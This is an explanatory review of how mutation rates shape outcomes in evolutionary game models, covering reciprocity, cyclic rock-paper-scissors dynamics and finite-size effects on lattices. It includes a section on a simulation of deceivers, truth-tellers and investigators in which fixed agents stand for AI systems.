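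When the cost of cooperating is more than half the benefit, the population cooperates little in the rare-mutation limit but can cooperate a great deal at higher mutation rates. At μ = 1, every update is random and cooperation is exactly one half. As μ decreases, average cooperation first falls towards zero, then jumps to a high level at around μ = 0.1 and falls again at around 10⁻⁴. Tkadlec and colleagues call the low region the *valley* and the high region the *hump*. With 100 individuals, the best mutation rates for cooperation were between 0.01 and 0.03, or between 0.03 and 0.05 when players also took their own last move into account.

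Three strategies are enough to reproduce both features: always defect, always cooperate, and *generous tit-for-tat*, which cooperates after cooperation and forgives a defection with probability q. With a benefit of 1, a cost of 0.7 and q = 0.1, the average payoffs per round are:

| | against always defect | against generous tit-for-tat | against always cooperate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always defect earns | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
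| Generous tit-for-tat earns | −0.07 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Always cooperate earns | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The valley arises because frequent mutation keeps all three strategies mixed in the population. Against equal numbers of each, unconditional defectors earn 0.37 on average, generous reciprocators 0.18 and unconditional cooperators −0.03. Selection therefore favours defection when μ is just below 1.

At the other extreme, the formulas for rare mutation show why cooperation doesn't last. In a population of 100 defectors, a lone reciprocator has about a 4 in a million chance of taking over, because reciprocators earn more than defectors only once there are about 27 of them. Defectors almost never displace reciprocators directly. But unconditional cooperators earn the same as reciprocators when nobody defects, so a single unconditional cooperator has a 1 in 100 chance of replacing the reciprocators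 by drift. The next defector is then almost certain to take over. As a result, the population spends more than 99.9% of its time defecting.

At an intermediate rate, mutation adds new reciprocators while earlier ones are still present, which helps them become numerous enough to do better than defectors. It also keeps a few defectors in a cooperative population. Reciprocators lose less to these defectors than unconditional cooperators do, so selection counters the drift toward unconditional cooperators that would otherwise leave the population open to exploitation. Between μ = 0.025 and 0.063, the population consists mostly of reciprocators and cooperates about 90% of the time.

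Tkadlec and colleagues tested this explanation by removing strategies. With only defectors and generous reciprocators, both the valley and the hump disappeared. When they replaced unconditional cooperators with a second copy of the defectors, cooperation was high at all sufficiently low mutation rates, even though two-thirds of mutants were now defectors. Unconditional cooperators therefore undermine cooperation when mutation is rare.

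Some of the effect occurs even when new strategies can't spread. In another set of simulations, individuals occasionally played a random strategy without adopting it, so nobody could copy it. The valley and the hump remained, but the hump was lower. In the three-strategy game with a cost of 0.7, this temporary variation never raised cooperation above one half.

Mutation supports cooperation differently in the two examples so far. In the public goods game with punishers, a population of cooperators is not stable, and mutation has to supply the punishers that make cooperating worthwhile. In the repeated game, cooperation among reciprocators is already stable against defectors, and mutation makes it easier to reach and maintain.

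Tkadlec and colleagues group the *traveller's dilemma* with the punishment game. Two players each name a whole number. Both receive the lower of the two, and whoever named it also gets a small reward. If everybody names 50, a player does better by naming 49, and repeated undercutting leads to the lowest number allowed. But when the reward is 2, the best choice against someone who picks at random between 2 and 100 is 98 or 99. Accordingly, simulated players learn to name high numbers when mutation is frequent and the reward is small.

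### When the extra mutants don't help

Random mutants usually benefit defectors most, because defectors can exploit the mutants that cooperate. *When and how does mutation-generated variation promote the evolution of cooperation?* separates this direct effect of meeting mutants from the indirect effect of meeting their descendants. In its simulations, the indirect effect let cooperative strategies invade populations of defectors under special conditions, including intermediate mutation rates. Much of the resulting cooperation came from individuals exploiting their partners' willingness to cooperate, and little came from strategies that triggered reciprocity. A rise in the cooperation rate therefore does not by itself show that reciprocity caused it.

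Mutation also has little to add where cooperation does well without it. According to Tkadlec and colleagues, several earlier studies varied the mutation rate and found no benefit, in many cases because they used payoffs that already favoured cooperation. A later simulation of repeated games, *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, fits this pattern. With 100 individuals, average cooperation was 82.5% without mutation and 75.6% at μ = 0.3. With eight runs per setting and standard errors of about four percentage points, even this difference could be chance. (The figure without mutation also measures where runs happened to reach fixation, so it needn't equal the limit as μ approaches 0.)

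Mutation can help cooperation in infinite populations as well as small ones. In *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015) added mutation to the replicator equation, which describes an infinite population. Unconditional defection dominates without mutation, but cooperation and defection alternate once mutation is added. They found this alternation under several different assumptions about which strategies mutate into which.

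### Why larger populations gain more

*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) extended this work to much larger populations. Its simulations are faster because each individual picks one partner per generation instead of playing everyone. A *memory-1* strategy gives four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. A *memory-2* strategy uses the last two rounds, so it needs 16.

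In a donation game where the cost is 95% of the benefit, there is almost nothing to gain from cooperating. Even so, a population of 1,000 with memory-1 strategies and β = 100 cooperates nearly all the time over a wide range of mutation rates:

| Mutation rate | Where the population spends its time |
| --- | --- |
| below 0.0001 | mostly defecting, with some cooperative periods |
| 0.005 to 0.05 | almost always cooperating |
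| above 0.05 | almost always in between |

Nowak counts a population as cooperative once its cooperation rate rises above 90% and until it falls below 70%, and as defecting once the rate falls below 10% and until it rises above 30%. The gap between each pair of thresholds prevents small fluctuations from counting as changes of state. When the mutation rate μ exceeds 0.05, the population crosses an *error threshold*, where mutation disrupts successful strategies faster than selection can restore them.

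Higher mutation rates destabilise defection in populations of both 100 and 1,000 individuals. At β = 10 and low mutation rates, each period of defection lasts about 270,000 generations with 100 individuals and 80,000 with 1,000, because defection persists until a suitable group of reciprocators appears. Near μ = 0.005, it lasts only a few hundred generations.

In a population of 100, cooperative periods get shorter as mutation becomes more frequent. In a population of 1,000, they are longest near μ = 0.0003, where they last about 50,000 generations, roughly two and a half times as long as when mutation is very rare. Nowak attributes the longer periods to a diverse community of strategies that slows the drift towards unconditional cooperation.

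The three-strategy game above shows why population size matters so much here. If 1% of the population defects, reciprocators earn only about 0.006 more than unconditional cooperators. With β = 10 and 100 individuals, this reduces the chance that an unconditional cooperator takes over from the reciprocators to about 1% of its neutral value. With 1,000 individuals the payoff difference is the same, but drift is weaker, and the chance is practically zero. The same share of defectors therefore protects reciprocators less in a small population. A population of 100 will also often have no defectors, and so no such protection, because ordinary fluctuations can easily remove the one defector expected.

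With memory-2 strategies, β = 10 and a cost-to-benefit ratio of about 0.95, the median scaled payoff, which equals the cooperation rate in the donation game, is 0.54 for N = 100 and 0.97 for N = 1,000. Both results use μ = 0.01, so the larger population also has ten times as many mutants per generation. The extra mutants are unlikely to explain the whole increase, because in other runs Nowak kept the number of mutants at ten per generation and cooperation still increased with N up to 100,000. When the cost was 99% of the benefit, cooperation failed completely below about 2,500 individuals.

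The effect of population size depends on the mutation rate. For the three-strategy game, Tkadlec and colleagues proved that cooperation disappears as N grows if μ approaches zero first. In Nowak's simulations, where μ stays within the favourable range, cooperation becomes more complete as N grows. A modeller who studies only the rare-mutation limit could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about population size as well as mutation.

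Stronger selection doesn't always help cooperation. In a population of 1,000, cooperation becomes the majority state at a mutation rate of μ ≈ 0.0001 when selection strength is β = 100, but not until μ ≈ 0.006 when β = 10,000. Such strong selection also makes defection harder to leave, so the population needs more mutants to escape it. A population of 100 with β = 10,000 spends at most about 15% of its time cooperating at any mutation rate.

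### Which mutants arise

The mutation rate determines only how often people try something else. In Nowak's model, mutants tend strongly towards extreme strategies. Each probability in a new strategy is set close to 0 with probability 1/3, close to 1 with probability 1/3, and otherwise drawn uniformly. Tit-for-tat's probabilities are all 0 or 1, so a memory-1 mutant has about a 1 in 67 chance of coming within 0.05 of it in all four probabilities under this scheme, compared with 1 in 160,000 under uniform draws.

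Without the bias, many games no longer reached the maximum payoff in the time simulated. With only extreme strategies, memory-2 players still succeeded but memory-1 players often failed. Nowak introduced the bias to speed up the discovery of effective strategies, so it isn't an estimate of how people or genes vary. Tkadlec and colleagues found a hump with uniform draws, so mutation can help without the bias, at least in less extreme games.

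García and Traulsen found the opposite tendency when they restricted which mutations could occur. Their result for repeated games, where changing one part of a strategy at a time gave less cooperation than changing everything at once, has a parallel in the public goods game with punishers and loners. If loners mutate at only a fraction ε of the rate of everyone else, the embedded chain above gives them a larger share of time than all the other types together when

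ε < 2/(N + 6)

With N = 100 and ε = 0.01, the population spends 65% of its time as loners and 33% as punishers, down from 94%. As N grows, a smaller ε is enough to produce this reversal.

They also examined a larger game with 24 strategies, in which everyone, including loners and defectors, can punish any of the three types. If a mutation can change only one part of a strategy, each strategy can mutate into five others instead of 23. At the selection intensity they highlighted, cooperators who punish defectors remained among the three most common strategies, but loners who punish nobody also entered the top three. In simulations of the repeated game at a higher mutation rate, the structure of mutation still mattered.

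*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* gives a more severe example. In a simple model where defectors, cooperators and reciprocators were each one mutation apart, cooperation predominated in large populations. When simulated robots had to evolve their behaviour from scratch, reciprocity never appeared, but it persisted in all 15 runs in which the experimenters added an average of one reciprocator per generation. A model that lets any strategy mutate directly into a reciprocator assumes such a supply of reciprocators.

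### How often do people explore?

Low mutation rates are reasonable for genes but harder to defend when mutation represents people trying out behaviour. *The future of theoretical evolutionary game theory* notes that much of the theory nevertheless concentrates on low rates. *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010) measured how people change strategies in a spatial game and found that they changed spontaneously more often than many models assume.

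*Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) analysed 400 people who played a prisoner's dilemma in groups of 16 for 25 rounds. Each player chose one action per round against four neighbours. The neighbours stayed the same in 15 groups and changed every round in the other ten. A change of action counted as a mutation if a cooperator surrounded by four cooperators defected in the next round, or a defector surrounded by four defectors cooperated. Copying a neighbour cannot explain such a change. The mutation rate fell during the game but remained substantial, with no significant difference between the two kinds of group.

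Even without a precise figure, this rules out the rare-mutation limit for such groups. For 16 individuals and neutral strategies, the approximation has an error of 5% at about μ = 0.0005. The players in a session together have 384 opportunities to change their action, so at that rate four sessions in five would contain no spontaneous change.

The measured rate counts only visible changes, so modellers whose mutants can redraw their old action should double it.

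For public goods games, Traulsen and colleagues suggest that exploration rates above 10% are reasonable. They point to experiments without punishment in which about 20% of players cooperate even though defecting earns more. In their imitation model with two strategies, exploration alone would produce that much cooperation only at a rate of about 35%. They acknowledge that their exploration rate also covers emotional decisions and attempts to outwit others. A model that treats all of these as random choice may reproduce the amount of cooperation without describing why people cooperate.

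In the data from Grujić and colleagues, players who had just defected were most likely to switch to cooperation when none of their neighbours had cooperated, and became less likely to switch as the number of cooperating neighbours rose. At least some of the changes counted as mutations therefore depended on the situation. For example, some players may have been trying to restart cooperation, which is neither copying nor a random draw.

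It is also unclear how much people copy. About 75% of actions matched the previous action of the most successful neighbour, but that neighbour had almost always defected, so anyone who defected for any reason seemed to be imitating. When Grujić and colleagues shuffled the neighbourhoods, the share of matches fell only slightly. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* reports a match above 70% and also notes that chance can look like imitation when there are only two actions. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, note that there had been little or no evidence that people in such games copy more successful opponents. They compared players who could see what others earned with players who could not, because only the first group could copy the more successful players.

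High exploration rates don't favour cooperation in all the models in this section. A rate above 10% would, if high enough, favour cooperators in the game with punishers, but it would put the repeated game in or near the valley, where cooperation is low. In simulations of the lattice experiment, Grujić and colleagues found that random exploration prevented cooperators from forming the clusters they need to benefit from fixed neighbours.

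The measured rates also refer to single actions, whereas a mutation in the models of reciprocity replaces a whole rule for responding to others. Someone who plays tit-for-tat may cooperate in one round and defect in the next without changing strategy. To choose μ for such a model, researchers would need to estimate how often people change their rule by following their responses over many rounds.

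## What does mutation do when strategies dominate one another in a cycle?

In rock-paper-scissors, every strategy can be beaten, so none can take over a population for long while the others are present. But each strategy also depends on the others to survive. If scissors dies out, nothing beats paper, and paper soon eliminates rock. Mutation can bring lost strategies back, and if it is frequent enough, it can also prevent their loss.

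### Why a finite population spirals outward

Let x, y and z be the fractions playing rock, paper and scissors, where a win pays 1 and a loss pays −s. The product xyz measures how evenly mixed the population is. It is largest, at 1/27, when each strategy has a third of the population, and zero when any strategy is missing. Under the replicator equation,

d ln(xyz)/dt = (1 − s)·[1 − 3(xy + yz + zx)]

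The term in square brackets is zero at the even mixture and positive everywhere else. In the standard zero-sum game, where s = 1, the product never changes, so an infinite population cycles for ever. Its closed orbits are *neutrally stable*, meaning that if a disturbance moves the population to another orbit, it stays there.

In a finite population, chance constantly causes such disturbances. In a simple form of pairwise comparison, an individual copies its role model with probability ½[1 + w(π_role − π_self)], where w is the selection intensity. In the zero-sum game, the expected value of xyz then falls by a fraction 3/N² per step, or 3/N per generation, for any w. The population drifts from orbit to orbit, on average outward, until it loses a strategy.

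Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2006), in *Coexistence versus extinction in the stochastic cyclic Lotka-Volterra model*, calculated how long this takes when two random individuals meet and the loser adopts the winner's strategy. They treated the distance from the even mixture as a random walk in two dimensions. If every individual reacts once per unit of time on average, the chance that a strategy has died out by time t depends only on t/N. Starting from the even mixture, their formula gives a chance of about 0.4% after N/10 units of time, 84% after N and 98% after 2N. The mean is about 0.62N. (The formula needs a value for the distance to the edge, and they used the midpoint of two estimates because it matched their simulations.)

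Schütt and Claussen (2010), in *Mean extinction times in cyclic coevolutionary rock-paper-scissors dynamics*, measured the time until the first strategy was lost, averaging 1,000 simulations for each setting. This took about 0.54N generations under all three copying rules, regardless of selection intensity. Three neutral strategies would last about 0.58N generations, so selection in the zero-sum game gives almost no protection against drift. A population of 100 keeps all three strategies for only about 54 generations, whereas the two strategies in the earlier coexistence game lasted about 30 billion.

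The optional public goods game is subject to the same drift. According to Traulsen and Hauert, an infinite population playing it also follows closed orbits if the multiplication factor r is above 2.

### When a larger population keeps all three

If a loss costs less than a win earns (s < 1), selection pulls the population towards the even mixture while noise pushes it away. Claussen and Traulsen (2008), in *Cyclic dominance and biodiversity in well-mixed populations*, compared the two by averaging the expected change in xyz over all mixtures. For the copying rule above, the average change per step is

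w(1 − s)/(420N) − 1/(20N²)

The noise term shrinks faster as N grows, so the average drift turns inward when

N > 21/[w(1 − s)]

With s = 0.8 and w = 0.45, this happens at about 233 individuals. Under the Moran process with weak selection, the threshold is 2 + 42/[w(1 − s)], or about 469 for the same values. Pairwise comparison with the Fermi function gives nearly the same result, with β in place of w.

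A population just above the threshold can still easily lose a strategy. The average weights all mixtures equally, but a population visits some more often than others. Selection's pull also vanishes at the even mixture, so noise always pushes the population away from there. In Schütt and Claussen's simulations, extinction times changed gradually. With s = 0.8 they grew exponentially with N, but under weak selection they grew so slowly that they differed little from those in the zero-sum game.

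If s > 1, selection and noise both push outward. Reichenbach and colleagues were motivated by experiments in which two of three *E. coli* strains died out in a well-mixed flask. Claussen and Traulsen report that the payoffs in this system correspond to s > 1, so those extinctions are not clear evidence of a finite-size effect. The payoffs in a cycle among three types of male lizard pull inward, and with these payoffs the drift can reverse at as few as 20 individuals.

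### Adding mutation to the replicator equation

Mobilia (2009), in *Oscillatory Dynamics in Rock-Paper-Scissors Games with Mutations*, added mutation to the infinite-population model. Let m be the rate at which an individual switches to each of the other two strategies. Strategy k loses users to mutation at rate 2m·x_k and gains them at rate m(1 − x_k), so

dx_k/dt = x_k(π_k − ⟨π⟩) + m(1 − 3x_k)

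The last term is mutation's pull towards equality, which here moves every frequency towards one third.

Near the even mixture, the size of the oscillations grows at rate (s − 1)/6 because of selection and shrinks at rate 3m because of mutation. The two balance at the critical rate

m_c = (s − 1)/18

which applies when s > 1, the population is infinite and well mixed, and all mutations are equally likely. The payoff for a win is fixed at 1, which sets the unit of time. The possible outcomes are:

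| | No mutation | m below m_c | m above m_c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s < 1 | spirals into the even mixture | – | spirals into the even mixture |
| s = 1 | closed orbit that depends on the start | – | spirals into the even mixture |
| s > 1 | ever larger swings, ever closer to extinction | stable cycle of fixed size | spirals into the even mixture |

For s ≤ 1, any positive m counts as above the critical rate. The population approaches the stable cycle, called a *limit cycle*, from inside or outside. With s = 1.225, for example, the critical rate m_c is 0.0125. At m = 0.02 the oscillations die away, and at m = 0.01 they continue with a period of about 10 time units. At m = 0.001 each strategy in turn nearly takes over and then nearly disappears.

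The same calculation gives a critical rate for pairwise comparison in a large population. If mutants draw from all three strategies, including their own, the even mixture becomes stable when

μ/(1 − μ) > β(s − 1)/12

With β = 1 and s = 1.2, sustained oscillation therefore requires a mutation rate μ below about 1.6%.

In *Nonlinear Dynamics of the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game with Mutations*, Toupo and Strogatz (2015) studied the game when only some mutations are possible. If the even mixture stays in balance, the critical rate is (s − 1)/3 divided by the number of permitted mutations. Permitting all six gives Mobilia's formula, while letting rock and paper mutate only into each other gives (s − 1)/6. A single permitted mutation shifts the balance point, but the critical rate is still close to (s − 1)/3 when s is just above 1. If paper mutates into rock fast enough, however, scissors dies out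 and the cycle ends. Toupo and Strogatz also found limit cycles when exactly two mutations were possible, but left open whether every pattern of mutation produces them.

### Mutation and noise together

A finite population can keep oscillating even where the equation predicts a steady mixture. Mobilia simulated 300 individuals with s = 0.5 and m = 0.01, well inside the steady region. Each run kept oscillating irregularly because random copying repeatedly disturbs the population, and the disturbances build up at its natural frequency. The average over 200 runs still settled at one third for each strategy because the runs were at different points in their cycles. A flat average over many runs therefore does not show that the population in each run is steady.

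These noise-driven oscillations shrink as N grows. The time the population takes to stray a given distance from the even mixture grows exponentially with N if selection and mutation together make that mixture stable, but only logarithmically if they make it unstable.

The zero-sum game shows how much mutation is needed to keep all three strategies present. Selection moves the population around the orbits without concentrating it anywhere, so under the linear copying rule a large population has the same stationary distribution as with three neutral strategies. If mutants can redraw their old strategy and μ is small, each strategy's typical deviation from one third is

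√(2/[9(1 + 2Nμ)])

| Mutations per generation, Nμ | Typical deviation from one third |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 43 percentage points |
| 1 | 27 |
| 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 3 |

If everyone in the population always used the same strategy, and the population spent equal time at each one, the deviation would be 47 points. For three neutral strategies under the Moran process, Traulsen and colleagues found that all mixtures are equally likely when the mutation rate from one strategy to each of the others is 1/(N + 3). Under the copying rule here, which is half as fast, this happens at about Nμ = 1.5. At lower mutation rates, one or two strategies are usually rare or absent.

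### Cycles of cooperation and defection

When mutation is very rare, the strategies take over the population one at a time, in the order of the cycle. The population's long-run average composition then depends on how long each strategy lasts before the next one replaces it. In the optional public goods game, for example, the population consists of loners half the time. This process can favour a strategy that isn't an equilibrium.

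Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, studied the strategies always defect, always cooperate and tit-for-tat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Always defect is the only strict equilibrium, meaning that anyone who switches from it alone does worse. Yet the population cycles from always defect to tit-for-tat to always cooperate and back to always defect. The long-run average can favour tit-for-tat.

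For example, suppose two players meet for ten rounds, cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 3, and tit-for-tat costs an extra 0.01 per round because it has to keep track of the other player's moves. The average payoffs per round are:

| | against always defect | against tit-for-tat | against always cooperate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always defect earns | 0 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Tit-for-tat earns | −0.11 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
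| Always cooperate earns | −1 | 2 | 2 |

Tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium, because a player surrounded by it earns 0.01 more by always cooperating. With 100 individuals, β = 0.1 and equal mutation rates, the fixation formula for pairwise comparison gives the chances of each takeover:

- A lone tit-for-tat player takes over a population of defectors with probability 2.6%. It does slightly worse than they do at first, but better once there are about eight of its kind.
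- A lone unconditional cooperator takes over from tit-for-tat with probability 1.05%, barely above the neutral 1%.
- A lone defector takes over from unconditional cooperators with probability 9.8%.

Tit-for-tat is the hardest of the three strategies to displace, so the population spends 68% of its time at tit-for-tat, 25% at always defect and 7% at always cooperate. An equilibrium strategy is protected from invasion only if selection is strong enough to eliminate mutants reliably. Here, selection against the first few tit-for-tat players among defectors is so weak that they often become numerous enough by chance to do better than the defectors.

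This is a finite-size effect. With 10,000 individuals and the same payoffs, tit-for-tat needs more than 600 users before it does better than defection, and the population spends about 94% of its time defecting.

Mistakes can have the same effect as the extra cost. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* explains that a single accidental defection between two tit-for-tat players can start a long series of retaliations, which unconditional cooperators avoid. In its example with 100 individuals, a lone tit-for-tat player takes over from defectors with probability 1.3%, again above the neutral value.

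### Deceivers, truth-tellers and investigators

A recent simulation study shows what a very small mutation rate does in a cyclic game. Song, Sarkadi and Han (2026), in *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception*, placed 900 agents on a square lattice, on a scale-free network (where a few agents have very many links) or in a well-mixed population. *Deceivers* exploit *truth-tellers*, who are honest but check nothing. *Investigators* are honest and pay to check what others tell them. In the main setting the payoffs, which measure advantage over the other player, are:

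| | against deceivers | against truth-tellers | against investigators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deceivers earn | 0 | 0.1 | −0.15 |
| Truth-tellers earn | −0.1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Investigators earn | 0.15 | −0.25 | 0 |

In this zero-sum cycle with unequal payoffs, deceivers beat truth-tellers, investigators beat deceivers, and truth-tellers beat investigators because checking lowers an investigator's payoff. Agents update their strategies by pairwise comparison of summed payoffs, with β = 10. The mutation rate is μ = 10⁻⁵, and a mutant can redraw the strategy it already had.

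Song and colleagues also ran the lattice model without mutation. The three strategies still rose and fell in turn, but the runs usually ended with everyone using the same strategy. Copying therefore creates the oscillation, and mutation allows it to resume after a strategy dies out.

Mutation at this rate does little to prevent such losses. The whole population averages 0.009 mutation events per generation, and mutation alone would take about 100,000 generations, the length of a run, to bring a population most of the way back to an even mixture. In the symmetric zero-sum game, a population of 900 loses its first strategy after about 490 generations.

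Song and colleagues average strategy frequencies over the last 5,000 generations of each run, and then over 20 runs. Each averaging window contains about 45 mutation events. About 15 redraw the same strategy and change nothing. If the population is uniform, another 15 introduce the strategy that loses to the current one, and these mutants soon disappear. That leaves about 15 that can move the cycle forward, or about one every 333 generations.

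In the well-mixed population, selection is so strong that each of these 15 mutants is almost certain to take over, which takes only about 15 generations. Once a strategy has been lost, the population is therefore uniform about 95% of the time. The apparent oscillation is a series of takeovers, each of which could start only after a mutation.

When mutations are rare, the population spends equally long, on average, in each uniform state before the mutant that beats it appears. Each strategy's average frequency is therefore one third, regardless of how large the payoff differences are. If all three strategies stayed present, as in the replicator equation, the average over an orbit would be 50% deceivers, 30% truth-tellers and 20% investigators. Raising the mutation rate could therefore shift the averages from one third each towards these values without any change in the game.

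The averages are also noisy. With about 15 takeovers per window, a strategy's share in a single run would typically differ from one third by about 12 percentage points. Averaging over 20 runs reduces this to about 3 points.

These figures are for a well-mixed population. On a lattice, different strategies can prevail in different areas, and all three may survive for much longer. *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* concludes that the range over which individuals interact is at least as important for coexistence as the rates at which strategies displace one another. But the mutation-free runs show that a lattice of 900 usually loses strategies too, and only mutation can then bring them back.

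The main experiments add fixed agents, which never change strategy and which Song and colleagues interpret as AI systems. On the lattice, fixed truth-tellers raised deception among the other agents to a peak of 85%, when 13% of the population was fixed. Fixed investigators raised truth-telling to a peak of 66%, when 29% of the population was fixed. Both effects follow the cycle, because a permanent supply of one strategy benefits the strategy that beats it.

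Fixed agents also keep their own strategy available for copying, so only the other two can disappear completely. At both peaks, one strategy stayed close to extinction among the adaptable agents for long periods. With 13% of the population fixed, a mutation to a given strategy occurs only about once every 380 generations, or 13 times in the averaging window. If the nearly extinct strategy disappears completely, the height of the peak could depend on how quickly mutation restores it. Song and colleagues tested other mutation rates for these experiments in a supplement, which provides the most direct evidence of how much the peaks depend on μ.

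## Can mutation make a small simulated network behave like a large one?

Cyclically competing strategies can coexist much longer on a lattice than in a well-mixed population, but a small lattice can still lose a strategy by chance and end up in a state that a larger one would almost never reach. The usual remedy is to simulate a larger lattice, which takes more computing time. In *Mutation mitigates finite-size effects in spatial evolutionary games*, Shen, He and colleagues (2024) tested whether a small lattice with rare mutation could give the same strategy frequencies as a larger one.

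### The large-lattice results

Their main test used the optional public goods game, which Szabó and Hauert had already simulated on lattices with 400 to 2,000 players per side. Opposite edges of the lattice are joined. Each player's payoff comes from one game with its four neighbours, so the group size is n = 5. Loners receive σ = 1. Players copy neighbours by pairwise comparison with β = 10, and a small cost of switching makes copying slightly less likely.

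Without mutation, the outcome on a large lattice depends on the multiplication factor r:

| r | Surviving strategies |
| --- | --- |
| below 2 | loners |
| 2 to 4.6005 | cooperators, defectors and loners |
| above 4.6005 | cooperators and defectors |

The lower threshold follows from the payoffs. In a fully cooperative group everyone earns r − 1, so below r = 2 even full cooperation gives a lower payoff than staying out. The upper threshold comes from simulations and has an uncertainty of 0.0005.

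Accidental losses are most likely near these thresholds, where one strategy is scarce. Just above r = 2, defectors form small islands among the cooperators, loners invade the islands, and cooperators then replace the loners. Szabó and Hauert found that as r approaches 2, the average frequency of defectors falls in proportion to r − 2, while the size of its fluctuations stays the same for a given lattice size. They therefore advise using a lattice large enough that the average number of defectors far exceeds its typical fluctuation. Fluctuations in frequency are inversely proportional to the lattice's side length, so the side must grow like 1/(r − 2). A simulation at r = 2.02 needs a side five times as long as one at r = 2.1, and so 25 times as many players. If the defectors die out, cooperators eventually take over the whole lattice.

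Loners are the scarce strategy just below the upper threshold. Losing them matters less there than at lower values of r, because cooperators can survive without loners once r exceeds about 4.526. Below that value, defectors take over when the loners are gone.

### What mutation changed

Shen and colleagues simulated lattices from 50×50 to 800×800. Each run lasted 10⁵ generations, and they averaged the frequencies over the last 5,000 generations and over 100 runs. Their text describes a time step as a single update, but 10⁵ updates would give each player on a 200×200 lattice only 2.5 chances on average to change strategy, so they presumably mean generations. A mutant always takes one of the other strategies.

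On a 200×200 lattice without mutation, defectors died out at r = 2.02, and loners could die out at r = 4.6. A mutation rate of μ = 10⁻⁶ kept all three strategies present and restored the large-lattice frequencies. Away from the thresholds, the small lattice already gave the right frequencies without mutation, and mutation at this rate barely changed them.

Shen and colleagues then varied μ from 10⁻¹⁰ to 1 and identified the range that reproduced the large-lattice results:

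| Lattice | r | Effective mutation rates | Mutations per generation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50×50 | 2.02 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ | 0.025 to 2.5 |
| 50×50 | 4.6 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 0.0125 to 0.025 |
| 200×200 | 2.02 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴ | 0.004 to 4 |
| 200×200 | 4.6 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ | 0.004 to 0.4 |

The paper is inconsistent about the smallest lattice. It calls 50×50 sufficient at μ = 10⁻⁶ when r = 4.6, but the effective range of mutation rates it reports for that case starts at μ = 5 × 10⁻⁶. At μ = 10⁻⁶, a 50×50 lattice has only one mutation every 400 generations.

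The benchmark at r = 4.6 is also less reliable than the one at r = 2.02. The threshold is uncertain enough that r = 4.6 could lie exactly on it, and loners would then eventually disappear from an infinite lattice. Agreement at r = 4.6 shows that the small lattice has about as few loners as the large one, but it is weak evidence that mutation preserves lasting coexistence of all three strategies.

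### Why the mutation rate must be neither too low nor too high

Mutants have to appear often enough to replace a lost strategy. A 200×200 lattice with μ = 10⁻⁶ averages 0.04 mutations per generation, or one every 25 generations. If defectors have died out, half of all mutants are defectors, so one appears about every 50 generations. At r = 2.02, a lone defector surrounded by cooperators earns 1.62 and each of its neighbours earns 0.62, so defection is practically certain to spread again.

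The timing matters because cooperators slowly replace loners once the defectors are gone. A fully cooperative group earns 0.02 more than loners do. If a defector appears while both cooperators and loners are still present, the cycle restarts. If it appears after the loners have died out, defection takes over the lattice unless a loner mutant appears in time.

The time a strategy needs to spread across a lattice is roughly proportional to the lattice's side length, L, and the wait for a mutant is proportional to 1/(L²μ). If these two times are comparable at the lowest effective mutation rate, that rate should fall roughly as 1/L³, or 64-fold between 50×50 and 200×200 lattices. Shen and colleagues report drops of 100-fold at r = 2.02 and 50-fold at r = 4.6.

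Above the effective range, mutants change the frequencies directly. At r = 2.02, extra defectors start new islands among the cooperators. At r = 4.6, mutation supplies a strategy that the large lattice hardly contains, which may be why the range ends at a lower rate than at r = 2.02. The upper limit at r = 2.02 is ten times higher on the smaller lattice, which is odd because a given μ disturbs each neighbourhood equally often on a lattice of any size. Results from small lattices scatter more, which might hide a shift that is visible on larger ones.

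Frequent mutation also breaks up the clusters in which cooperators protect one another. *How mutation affects evolutionary games on graphs* shows mathematically that mutation weakens the clustering of strategies. *Evolutionary Dynamics Based on Reputation in Networked Populations with Game Transitions* (2025) reports a collapse of cooperation in simulations with mutation and reputation, and attributes it to defectors appearing too often inside cooperative clusters.

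Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues measured this effect on a lattice with punishers in *Defector-accelerated cooperativeness and punishment in public goods games with mutations* (2010). In one example, cooperators who punished defectors dominated the population up to a mutation rate of about μ = 10⁻³. At about 10⁻² and above, defectors rose to nearly 100% of the population, because mutation mixed the strategies almost as thoroughly as if everyone could meet everyone else.

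The highest safe rate depends on the model. In the changing network of Hatzopoulos and Jensen, where 100 individuals could not sustain both cooperation and defection, a mutation rate of 0.01, or one mutation per generation, restored coexistence at frequencies close to the predicted ones. Their formula for a large population implies that this rate lowers the share of cooperators by about 2% of its value, but the formula includes only the effect of mutation on payoffs and omits its direct pull towards equal frequencies. On the 50×50 lattice, a rate of 0.01 would be ten times too high at r = 2.02 and a thousand times too high at r = 4.6.

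### Why rare mutation can give a different answer in a well-mixed population

Mutation can reproduce the large-lattice result because strategies coexist stably on the large lattice, and the small lattice only occasionally loses one. Suppose a 200×200 lattice keeps all three strategies for 10,000 generations on average before losing one. At μ = 10⁻⁶, the missing strategy returns after about 50 generations, so it is absent only about 0.5% of the time. At μ = 10⁻⁹, it would take 50,000 generations to return and would be absent more than 80% of the time.

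Lowering μ further on a lattice of fixed size therefore leads to the rare-mutation limit, in which the population is almost always uniform, rather than bringing the result closer to that of a large lattice without mutation. To approximate the large lattice, a modeller has to let N grow before μ approaches zero.

A well-mixed population playing the optional public goods game has no stable coexistence. Under strong selection and rare mutation, its long-run shares are 25% cooperators, 25% defectors and 50% loners for every r between 2 and 5. On a large lattice, the shares depend strongly on r, with hardly any defectors just above r = 2 and hardly any loners just below r = 4.6.

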